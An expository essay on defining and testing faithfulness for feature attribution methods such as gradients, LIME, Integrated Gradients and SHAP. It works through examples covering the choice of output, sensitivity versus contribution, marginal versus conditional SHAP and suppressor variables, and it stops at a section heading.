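# Formalising faithfulness for feature attribution: from "scores reflect influence" to a criterion that can be tested

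## What attribution scores are and why "reflects influence" cannot be tested

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input made up of features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, the pixels of a scan or the words of a review, and outputs a prediction. An attribution method then gives each feature a numerical score, which people read as a measure of how much that feature mattered.

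Attribution scores are popular. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project with an explanation method, and 70.6% had used feature attribution, across 16 different techniques. Lenders in the United States are legally required to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss a bank's proposal to choose those reasons by attribution score.

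None of this works if the scores misdescribe the model. Researchers call the requirement that scores describe what the model actually does *faithfulness*, and hardly anyone disputes it. Definitions are another matter. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model go through 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness and only 11% as containing any formal definition of an explainability objective. (A hand check of 25 answers agreed with the language model 88% of the time. The percentages are rough, then, but errors on that scale would not close the gap.)

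### Four ways of computing a score

A probabilistic classifier is a function C that takes a class l and an input x = (x_1, …, x_k) with k features, and returns a number between 0 and 1, the class probability C_l(x). The probabilities of all classes at one input add up to 1. An attribution method is a function that takes the classifier, the class and the input, and returns k real numbers, s_1(x), …, s_k(x), one score for each feature. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) uses essentially this set-up. A program that returned random numbers would count as an attribution method under this definition, so faithfulness requires a further condition.

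Four methods recur throughout the literature. The simplest is the gradient of the class probability, which Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed as an "explanation vector":

s_i(x) = ∂C_l(x) / ∂x_i

A positive entry means that the probability rises when feature i rises a little from its present value. The absolute value gives the steepness.

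LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works by imitation. The program makes many variants of the input by switching parts of it off at random (deleting words, greying out patches of an image), records the class probability for each variant, and fits a simple linear model, a surrogate, to the results. The scores are the coefficients w that minimise

Σ_z π_x(z) · (C_l(z) − w·z′)² + Ω(w)

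Here z′ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which parts remain in variant z, π_x(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from x, and Ω(w) is a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small.

The other two methods need a baseline, a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) that stands for the absence of the features. For images it is often a black picture, for tables the average row or a sample of rows. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify it by the way people assign blame: to hold a cause responsible is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

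s_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂C_l(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, the Shapley value:

s_i(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features other than i, and v(S) is the expected class probability when only the features in S are known. The score for feature i is the change in expected probability when i is revealed, averaged over all orders of revealing the features one at a time.

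These formulas give different numbers for the same prediction. Potyka and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, squashed into a probability) to tell genuine banknotes from forged ones by statistics of their images. For one note in the test set, they obtained these values:

| Feature | Weight in the classifier | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | −10.240 | −0.536 | −0.270 | −0.443 |
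| Skewness | −7.508 | −0.393 | −0.212 | −0.014 |
| Kurtosis | −7.001 | −0.366 | −0.167 | −0.042 |
| Entropy | 0.284 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

### What "reflect" leaves open

Potyka and colleagues begin with the usual informal requirement that a feature's score should "reflect" the feature's influence on the probability of the class at the given input. They call this "rather vague", and the table shows why, because we can't use the requirement to decide which column is faithful.

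One can measure a feature's influence on the class probability or on the logit, the raw number that the classifier converts into a probability. Shanklin and colleagues allow for either. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the logit is the column of weights, so variance scores −10.240 for the logit and −0.536 for the probability. Within a single input, the two scores differ by the same factor for every feature, but that factor changes from input to input because the curve from logits to probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. A feature can therefore look negligible on the probability scale merely because the classifier is already sure. One must also choose which class to measure. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that test results can depend on whether one follows the model's confidence in the class it predicted or in the correct class.

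Measuring a feature's influence also requires choosing how to change the feature, and the informal requirement does not specify this. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the function f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 · x_2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores for the same model and prediction become 0 and 1, since only the second feature now differs between baseline and input. SHAP involves a similar choice, because the unknown features can be filled in either with values that are typical given the known ones or with values drawn regardless of them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two procedures agree only if the features are independent.

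The correct score also depends on how much the feature changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and nudging the feature slightly doesn't change the output. But moving the feature from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the feature accounts for the entire output. Scores of 0 and 1 are therefore both correct, but for changes of different sizes.

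"Reflects influence" also doesn't specify whether scores must match influence in sign, order or size. In the banknote table, all three methods agree on every sign, so a criterion based only on signs could not separate them. If the order must match as well, SHAP differs from the other two because it ranks kurtosis above skewness. The methods do not agree on size. The gradient makes variance about 1.4 times as important as skewness, while SHAP makes it about 32 times as important.

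SHAP's score of −0.014 for skewness may still be right. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score equals its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A heavily weighted feature therefore gets a score near zero when its value is close to average, and something similar may have happened with this banknote. Whether −0.014 is right depends on whether the score is meant to describe how the classifier treats skewness in general or how far this note's skewness moved the output, and "reflect" could mean either.

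One possible repair is to call scores faithful when the surrogate behind them predicts the classifier's output well near the input, which is roughly how Ribeiro and colleagues use the word. Potyka and colleagues object that a surrogate can fit well and still misrepresent the classifier. In their lending example, most members of some ethnic group in the data have low incomes, and a classifier has learned to give everyone in the group a low credit score. A surrogate that uses income alone may match the classifier's outputs closely, but its coefficients will wrongly show ethnicity as irrelevant.

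A more basic objection in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) is that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so importance is defined as whatever the algorithm computes. That is a little harsh, since a surrogate can fit the model badly and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well it fits. But the surrogate in the lending example did fit well.

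### Faithful and convincing are different things

Without a definition of faithfulness, people tend to judge attribution scores by whether they make sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this measures *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, rather than faithfulness, how accurately it represents the model's reasoning. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because an odd-looking one would at least have raised suspicion.

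Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need it. Comparing explanations with human annotations of the "right" evidence does not help either, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should often look mistaken. An improvement in users' performance also proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights would not show which words influenced the prediction.

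A recent experiment shows that plausibility can change largely independently of faithfulness. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds, with planted shortcuts such as a coloured square correlated with the class. Some of their training objectives penalised the model when importance fell outside the garment. These objectives raised the explanations' agreement with the garment's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and the explanations did not reliably become more faithful on tests that alter the input.

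Jacovi and Goldberg found "no consistent and formal definition" of faithfulness in the literature, only a collection of tests. Each test makes sense only under an assumption that often went unstated, and they sorted these assumptions into three kinds.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method can be tested by building a second model that makes the same decisions as the original. If the method explains the two differently, it is unfaithful. Sundararajan and colleagues adopt a similar axiom, which requires identical scores for networks that compute the same function. This is reasonable for scores that describe how outputs depend on inputs, but wrong for scores meant to describe the steps inside the network, because different steps can compute the same function.

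Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method then fails if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical inputs that have nearly identical outputs. The condition on the outputs matters because, as Potyka and colleagues point out, some classifiers' outputs change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and faithful scores for such a classifier should change sharply too.

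The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It underlies tests that erase the highest-scoring words and check whether the decision changes. The product x_1 · x_2 violates it. Starting from (0, 0), raising either feature alone leaves the product at 0, so neither feature has an independent contribution. Jacovi and Goldberg report that people rely on this assumption but do not endorse it themselves.

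With assumptions like these, researchers can keep finding counterexamples indefinitely, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field was doing just that. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from it on some inputs. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed grading faithfulness by degree instead of yes or no. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or in one region of the input space but not in another. This seems right, but grading faithfulness requires a scale, and they left the question of what it should measure to the field as an open challenge.

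In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the faithfulness requirement itself "vague and incomplete". They consider text classifiers with two parts, a selector that picks some words and a predictor that sees only those words. By the accepted standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. Yet the selector could encode its own prediction in the positions of the words it picks, regardless of their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network on the positions alone. For three such systems that sort news articles into four topics, it reached between 35% and 42% accuracy, against 25% by chance. They concede that this does not prove the predictors used the signal, but the accepted standard does not rule this out. Readers of the highlighted words assume that the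 predictor relied on their meaning, but the definition of faithfulness did not include that assumption.

### What a usable criterion has to contain

Scores become testable once someone states exactly what they claim. Haufe and colleagues say it is unreasonable to call a mapping from features to numbers an explanation until the numbers have a formal interpretation. For the scores in the banknote table, the claim must specify which output is measured, how the feature is changed and by how much, and whether the scores must match the resulting change in output in sign, order or size.

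There must also be a way to check the claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish proofs that a method has a property under stated assumptions from measurements on particular models and data, and a criterion can use either. It must also be possible for a method to fail the criterion. Their checklist for explainability papers includes whether some experiment could refute the main claim. No experiment could refute the claim that LIME's scores reflect importance if importance is defined as whatever LIME returns.

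Completeness has all of these ingredients. It holds when the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients satisfies it for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and anyone can check it by adding up the scores. The gradient fails it on the function that goes flat, where the score is 0 but the outputs differ by 1.

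Requiring the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline is still far too weak to define faithfulness. For example, the function min(x_1, x_2) returns the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the scores (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½). Both pairs add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. The scores (−5, 6) also add up to 1, so they would meet the requirement too. To rule them out, we need a condition on each score separately, such as those Potyka and colleagues later wrote for sign and size.

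## First decision: which output, and which kind of influence

Before writing a condition on each individual score, we have to choose which output and which kind of change to compare the score with. We also have to decide whether the scores should describe the classifier or the part of the world that it predicts.

### Probability or logit

A classifier with several classes usually computes one logit z_l(x) for each class l and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

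C_l(x) = exp(z_l(x)) / Σ_m exp(z_m(x))

Much attribution work explains the logit. Sarpong and Commey, for example, treat it as the output throughout their survey of attribution methods. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that logits can change without changing the probabilities. If the same function g(x) is added to every logit, the factor exp(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same at every input. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of g. With g(x) = 100 · x_7, the gradient of every logit with respect to feature 7 increases by 100, although the feature's effect on the probabilities is unchanged.

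One could therefore give a classifier almost any logit gradients without changing any prediction. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that these gradients mostly reflect what images of the class look like. One can read a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of its class, and its gradient then points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes with an extra objective that pulls the implicit density towards the real data. The gradients of these networks were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that one can replace without hurting accuracy, even when accuracy was measured on the ordinary network. Gradients from a different network can hardly describe how the ordinary network in particular works, so the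 result supports their suspicion.

The gradient of the probability doesn't have this problem. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive it from the softmax formula, and one can arrange their result as

∂C_l/∂x_i = C_l · Σ_{m≠l} C_m · (∂z_l/∂x_i − ∂z_m/∂x_i)

The probability depends only on differences between logits. If a feature raises all logits at the same rate, its probability gradient is zero, even if its gradient for each logit is large. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the dog. The heatmap for the probability subtracts the maps of the competing classes, which removes the dog.

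The same formula shows why probabilities flatten when the classifier is nearly certain of class l. Every other C_m is close to 0, and the whole gradient shrinks with them. The flattening also mutes the effect of larger changes to the input. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a hospital triage note contains two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds, log(C/(1 − C)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. If the log-odds had started at 0.85, the same drop of 1.7 would have cut the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

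Log-odds avoid both difficulties. They don't flatten near 0 and 1, and adding the same function to every logit doesn't change them, because they are computed from the probabilities. With two classes, they equal the difference between the two logits. The single logit of a logistic regression is already the log-odds, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection doesn't apply to the weights in the banknote table. Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so a program has to clip the probabilities first. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports that clipping at 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001 gave almost identical rankings of the features.

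For SHAP, one must also say whether the program converts between probabilities and log-odds before or after averaging. SHAP averages over many possible values of the unknown features, so the scores depend on this order, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes for credit scoring. For example, two loan applicants with default probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 have an average probability of 0.745, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.07, but the average of their log-odds is about 2.30.

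The choice of output can change attribution rankings in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested this on a language model, which at each step is a classifier over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). For the same chosen token, Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to explain the logit, the probability and the log-probability, then compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. Over 120 questions, the average rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability.

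The last figure can be explained by how Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path. The gradient of log C is the gradient of C divided by C. At any single point, this divides every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged, but the divisor changes along the path, so the ranking of the totals can change. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. In a separate test on the same model, Nguyen found that the scores missed completeness by a median of 47% even with 200 steps along the path. I would therefore not rely on the exact correlations, although their direction is what the formulas predict.

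Advice conflicts on which output to explain. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the classifier is confident, such as the heatmap method Grad-CAM. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the opposite pattern, with heatmap methods in the Grad-CAM family doing better when explaining probabilities and methods that integrate gradients doing better with logits. A benchmark can show which output makes a method look good, but it cannot settle which output to explain, because that choice should depend on what the user wants explained.

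For scores meant to describe a classifier's predictions, this rules out the individual logit when there are more than two classes. Probability and log-odds are both still defensible, but any comparison of methods must use the same one for all of them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) adopts this rule because a difference in the output being explained would otherwise look like a difference in quality.

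### Local sensitivity or contribution

Once the output is fixed, a score can still describe either how the output responds to a tiny change in the feature (local sensitivity) or how much of the output's difference from a baseline the feature accounts for (contribution). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues drew this distinction in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), calling the two kinds of method "local" and "global". The second label is unfortunate because "global" more often refers to explanations of a whole model.

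Their illustration is a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05 · x_1 + 10 · x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital in the first investment and $10 in the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 compared with investing nothing, and the second $10,000. The two measures therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, even though the model is linear.

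Signs can reverse too. Take a classifier with two features,

C(x_1, x_2) = σ(2x_1 − x_2), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and explain its output at the input (1, 1) against the baseline (2, 0). Four probabilities are enough for the whole calculation:

| x_1 | x_2 | 2x_1 − x_2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) | 4 | 0.982 |
| 1 (input) | 0 (baseline) | 2 | 0.881 |
| 2 (baseline) | 1 (input) | 3 | 0.953 |
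| 1 (input) | 1 (input) | 1 | 0.731 |

The slope of σ is C(1 − C), which at the input is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. Multiplying by the weights 2 and −1 gives the gradient, (+0.393, −0.197). Raising x_1 a little raises the probability, and raising x_2 a little lowers it.

The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can move from their baseline values to their input values. Moving x_1 first changes the probability by 0.881 − 0.982 = −0.101, and moving it second changes the probability by 0.731 − 0.953 = −0.222, so its score is −0.161. For x_2, the corresponding changes are 0.953 − 0.982 = −0.029 and 0.731 − 0.881 = −0.150, so its score is −0.090. The two scores add up to −0.251, the full change in probability from 0.982 to 0.731.

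So feature 1 has a score of +0.393 by one method and −0.161 by the other, and neither is a mistake. For example, x_1 could be income, x_2 debt and C the probability that a loan applicant will repay. If this applicant's income rose from 1 to 1.1, the probability would rise from 0.731 to 0.769. But the applicant earns less than the reference applicant, and that shortfall is the main reason the probability is lower. The −0.161 reflects this shortfall, so it does not mean that earning less would help.

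A gradient estimates a change in output only once it is multiplied by the change in the feature, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) stresses. Here x_1 fell by 1 and x_2 rose by 1, so the products are −0.393 and −0.197. Their signs now agree with the Shapley values, but their sum, −0.590, is more than twice the real change in output because σ is steeper at the input than along most of the path from the baseline.

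The reversal also depends on the baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the Shapley values at the same input are +0.421 and −0.190, which match the gradient in sign. The gradient needs no baseline, but it describes influence only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

That neighbourhood can be very small. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a low, rapid ripple, ε · sin(mx), to a model's loss function barely changes the loss but can change its gradient enormously. The same is true of a probability away from 0 and 1. A ripple of height 0.001 with m = 1,000 changes the output by at most 0.001 but the slope by as much as 1, enough to outweigh the 0.393 above. The new gradient would be faithful to local sensitivity but useless to anyone planning a change of realistic size.

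Ancona and colleagues recommend local scores for finding out how to change an input to get a different output, and contributions for measuring the effect of a feature's presence. They think people who want an explanation usually want contributions. That may be true of a doctor who wants to know why a scan got a high score, but a rejected applicant might reasonably want both kinds of score.

The choice of output also affects this. On the log-odds scale, the contributions in the example are −2 and −1 whichever feature changes first. On the probability scale, the effect of x_1 ranges from −0.101 to −0.222 depending on the value of x_2, so part of the effect belongs to the two features jointly. This interaction comes entirely from the nonlinear conversion of log-odds to probabilities.

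### Holding the other features fixed or letting them follow

A partial derivative holds every other feature fixed, but in real data features usually change together. People with higher incomes tend to have larger mortgages, and neighbouring pixels brighten together. The two ways of filling in unknown features for SHAP differ in whether they account for these relationships. The conditional version fills in the unknown features based on the known ones. The marginal version fills them in without regard to the known ones, which amounts to changing some inputs by hand and leaving the rest alone.

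The difference is starkest when a classifier ignores a feature that happens to copy another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the function f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal to each other. At the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
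|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x_1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_2 | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. In the conditional version, x_2 = 1 implies that x_1 = 1, so the output is 1. The resulting scores are (¼, ¼), so x_2 gets half the credit in a function that doesn't contain it. The marginal version gives (½, 0).

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right in principle. They distinguish a feature of a person or object in the world from the number entered into the program. Features in the world may cause one another in complicated ways, but only the entered numbers cause the program's output, and any of them can be changed while the others stay fixed. The marginal expectation gives the effect of such a change, and computing it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones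 as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was better than the definition, and they wanted to stop others from trying to correct it.

The objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the classifier on impossible inputs. Computing the ½ in the third row requires evaluating f at (0, 1), which never occurs. This is harmless for f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 because we can see the formula, but a trained model has had no training data at that point, so its output there may be an accident of training.

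Since x_1 and x_2 are always equal, the functions x_1, x_2 and x_1 · x_2 give the same output on every input that occurs. At (1, 1), the conditional scores are (¼, ¼) for all three, while the marginal scores are (½, 0), (0, ½) and (¼, ¼) respectively. Conditional scores therefore cannot distinguish models that agree on the data, even if one uses only x_1 and another only x_2. Marginal scores do distinguish them, but only by their outputs on inputs that never occur.

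Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether this hypothetical behaviour matters depends on what the scores are for. They tried both versions on two tasks. In the lending task, they trained a logistic regression on a large set of peer-to-peer loans and ranked each applicant's features by score. They then reset up to ten features to their averages in that order and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, so the experiment illustrates the argument for marginal scores more than it tests it. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score (its weight times its deviation from the average) is exactly the amount by which resetting the feature lowers the output.

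The aim of the biological task was to find which genes affect a drug response, regardless of which genes a particular model used. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional scores also credit the correlated genes that the model dropped. But marginal scores did as well when they fitted a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

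In the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with the features in the model. This is false as a description of what the model computes. It could be useful to an auditor as a warning that a model may depend on a sensitive attribute through its proxies, although the auditor could also find proxies by checking correlations directly.

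If faithfulness means that scores describe what the model does, a feature the model never reads should score zero, and the marginal version is the natural choice. The objection about impossible inputs still matters for complicated models, so the baseline should avoid such inputs where possible, or users should at least check how much of a score comes from them. Anyone who uses conditional scores should state that they combine facts about the model with facts about the data.

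### Influence on the model or association with the target

A feature can also be useless for predicting the target by itself and still be indispensable to the model. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. The simplest example in Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, has a target z that is either −1 or 1 and two features:

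x_1 = z + η and x_2 = η

Here η is noise unrelated to z. Since x_2 is only noise, it carries no information about the target by itself. But x_1 contains the same noise, so the linear model f(x) = x_1 − x_2 recovers z perfectly.

To get round numbers, let η be −1 or 1 with equal probability. A model given only x_2 can do no better than chance. A model given only x_1 can be right 75% of the time, because x_1 is 0 half the time, which gives no information about the target. With both features, accuracy is 100%. When z = 1 and η = −1, the input is (0, −1) and the output is 1. The marginal Shapley values for f are then (0, 1), which gives all the credit to the feature that is unrelated to the target. The conditional values are (½, ½), so the suppressor x_2 still gets credit when the missing features are drawn from their distribution given the known ones.

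Most methods behave similarly. Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores for the best possible linear classifier when the two features have correlated Gaussian noise. The suppressor's weight, and hence its gradient, is −c · s_1/s_2 times the informative feature's weight, where c is the correlation and s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations of the noise. With c = 0.8 and noise twice as large in x_1 as in x_2, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times the informative feature's in absolute value. Tests that delete a feature or shuffle its values also credit the suppressor, because prediction errors grow without it.

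Haufe and colleagues regard this as a serious failure. They propose the *statistical association property*, which allows a method to give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Without that guarantee, they argue, one cannot use the scores to discover real relationships, decide what to change in the world, or check a model against expert knowledge. They think suppressors are common. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a good model would still use age to adjust the reading because normal blood pressure rises with age.

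A suppressor's score is easy to misread, as an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the paper's simplified model, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The model assumes that 15% of patients have diabetes and that breakfast has no effect on who does. Suppose the reading is 140. After 60 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading is about 109 for a healthy patient and 149 for a diabetic one, so the probability of diabetes is roughly 93%. After 110 grams, the expected readings are 129 and 169, and the probability is about 0.5%. A good classifier must therefore lower its output when carbohydrate increases and the reading stays the same, and Shapley values show a negative relevance for carbohydrate.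 Someone who took these values as a claim about health would wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Haufe and colleagues blame such confusions on the field's habit of designing algorithms first and looking for uses afterwards. They want researchers to first find out what an explanation's users need to know, then turn that need into a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs and a doctor who wants to know whether a model relies on biologically relevant features have different problems, so they may need different methods.

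That demand seems right to me, but the statistical association property is the wrong requirement for faithfulness. In the example above, compare the input (0, −1) with the baseline (0, 0). They differ only in x_2, and their outputs are 1 and 0. Under Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom, a feature must get a non-zero score if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. The association property requires a score of zero for x_2, so no method can satisfy both. A score of zero would also hide the only change that affected the output.

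Haufe and colleagues also consider a subtler variant in which x_1 = y − x_2, where y is the target, and the model adds the two features. If x_2 changes in the world, x_1 changes by the opposite amount, so the sum stays at y and the output doesn't change. They think such examples cast doubt on what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Janzing and colleagues resolve much of this by distinguishing between changing a feature in the world and changing the number entered into the model. Changing the entered x_2 while leaving the entered x_1 alone changes the output one for one. The score for x_2 should therefore be non-zero if it describes the program, and zero if it describes the consequences of acting in the world.

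Another weakness of the association property is that it considers features one at a time, which Martin and Haufe warn misses information that exists only in combination. Their printed example, the product of two coin flips, doesn't quite show this, because each flip alone already shifts the probability of the product being 1. A better example is exclusive-or, where the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Either coin alone is independent of the target, but together they determine it. The association property would require both coins to score zero, even in a classifier that uses only those two coins.

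Their proposal, cc-Shapley, keeps such combinations. It measures how much a feature reveals about the target when the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. In the diabetes example, setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its link with breakfast, so carbohydrate reveals nothing about the target and scores zero. Computing these scores requires knowing which variables cause which. The formula also contains the target but not the classifier, so it would give the same scores whether or not a particular classifier used carbohydrate.

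In hiring, the two kinds of score could lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a test underrates one group of applicants by a fixed amount, and a model uses group membership to add that amount back. A faithful score for group membership will be non-zero, because changing it changes the output. Haufe and colleagues point out that such a non-zero weight may remove the attribute's influence from the final prediction. We can't tell correction from discrimination without knowing how the test scores came about, and no attribution score computed from the model alone contains that information.

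## Writing a condition on the sign of the scores

An attribution score should at least have the right sign. If income has a positive score, a slightly higher income should raise the class probability and a slightly lower one should reduce it. Potyka and colleagues call this requirement *qualitative faithfulness*.

To state it exactly, let C_l(x_−i, t) be the class probability when feature i takes the value t and every other feature keeps its value from the input x. An attribution method is *locally qualitatively faithful* if, for every input x and class l, there is a distance ε > 0 such that the following holds for every feature i and every value t ≠ x_i within ε of x_i:

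- If s_i(x) > 0, then C_l(x_−i, t) > C_l(x) when t > x_i, and C_l(x_−i, t) < C_l(x) when t < x_i.
- If s_i(x) < 0, then C_l(x_−i, t) < C_l(x) when t > x_i, and C_l(x_−i, t) > C_l(x) when t < x_i.

The condition covers small changes to one feature at a time, and only the sign of the feature's score has to match the sign of the change in the model's output. The choice between probability and log-odds no longer matters, because one rises exactly when the other does.

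This condition rules out the scores (−5, 6) for min(x_1, x_2) at the input (1, 3), which completeness allowed. Near that input the minimum is x_1, so raising x_1 raises the output and −5 has the wrong sign. The 6 fails too, because a positive score requires the output to change, and moving x_2 slightly doesn't change it. Integrated Gradients' scores of (1, 0) pass, but the Shapley values (½, ½) fail on the second feature, which affects the output only once it drops below 1.

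So the definition requires a score's sign to match the feature's local sensitivity rather than its contribution. In the loan example, income's Shapley value of −0.161 was a correct contribution, but it fails the sign condition because a higher income would raise the probability. The same happens whenever increasing a feature always raises the probability and the feature's value is below the baseline. This may partly explain why SHAP's signs often disagreed with the weights of a logistic regression in Potyka and colleagues' experiments.

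Potyka and colleagues equate their condition with "demand monotonicity", a property listed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), but the two conditions differ. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score should only increase with the feature. For C(x) = σ(x), the gradient has the right sign at both x = 0 and x = 2, but it falls from 0.25 to 0.105, which violates demand monotonicity. The contribution C(x) − C(b) rises with x, as demand monotonicity requires, but it has the wrong sign, negative, whenever x is below the baseline b.

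The local condition has stronger relatives, which differ in how far the sign must hold and in whether a zero score makes any claim:

| Version | Where the sign must hold | What a zero score means |
|---|---|---|
| Local | within some distance ε of the input | no claim |
| Global | over the feature's whole range | no claim |
| Strong local | within some distance ε of the input | changing the feature has no effect within ε |
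| Strong global | over the feature's whole range | changing the feature never has an effect |

### A classifier that changes direction

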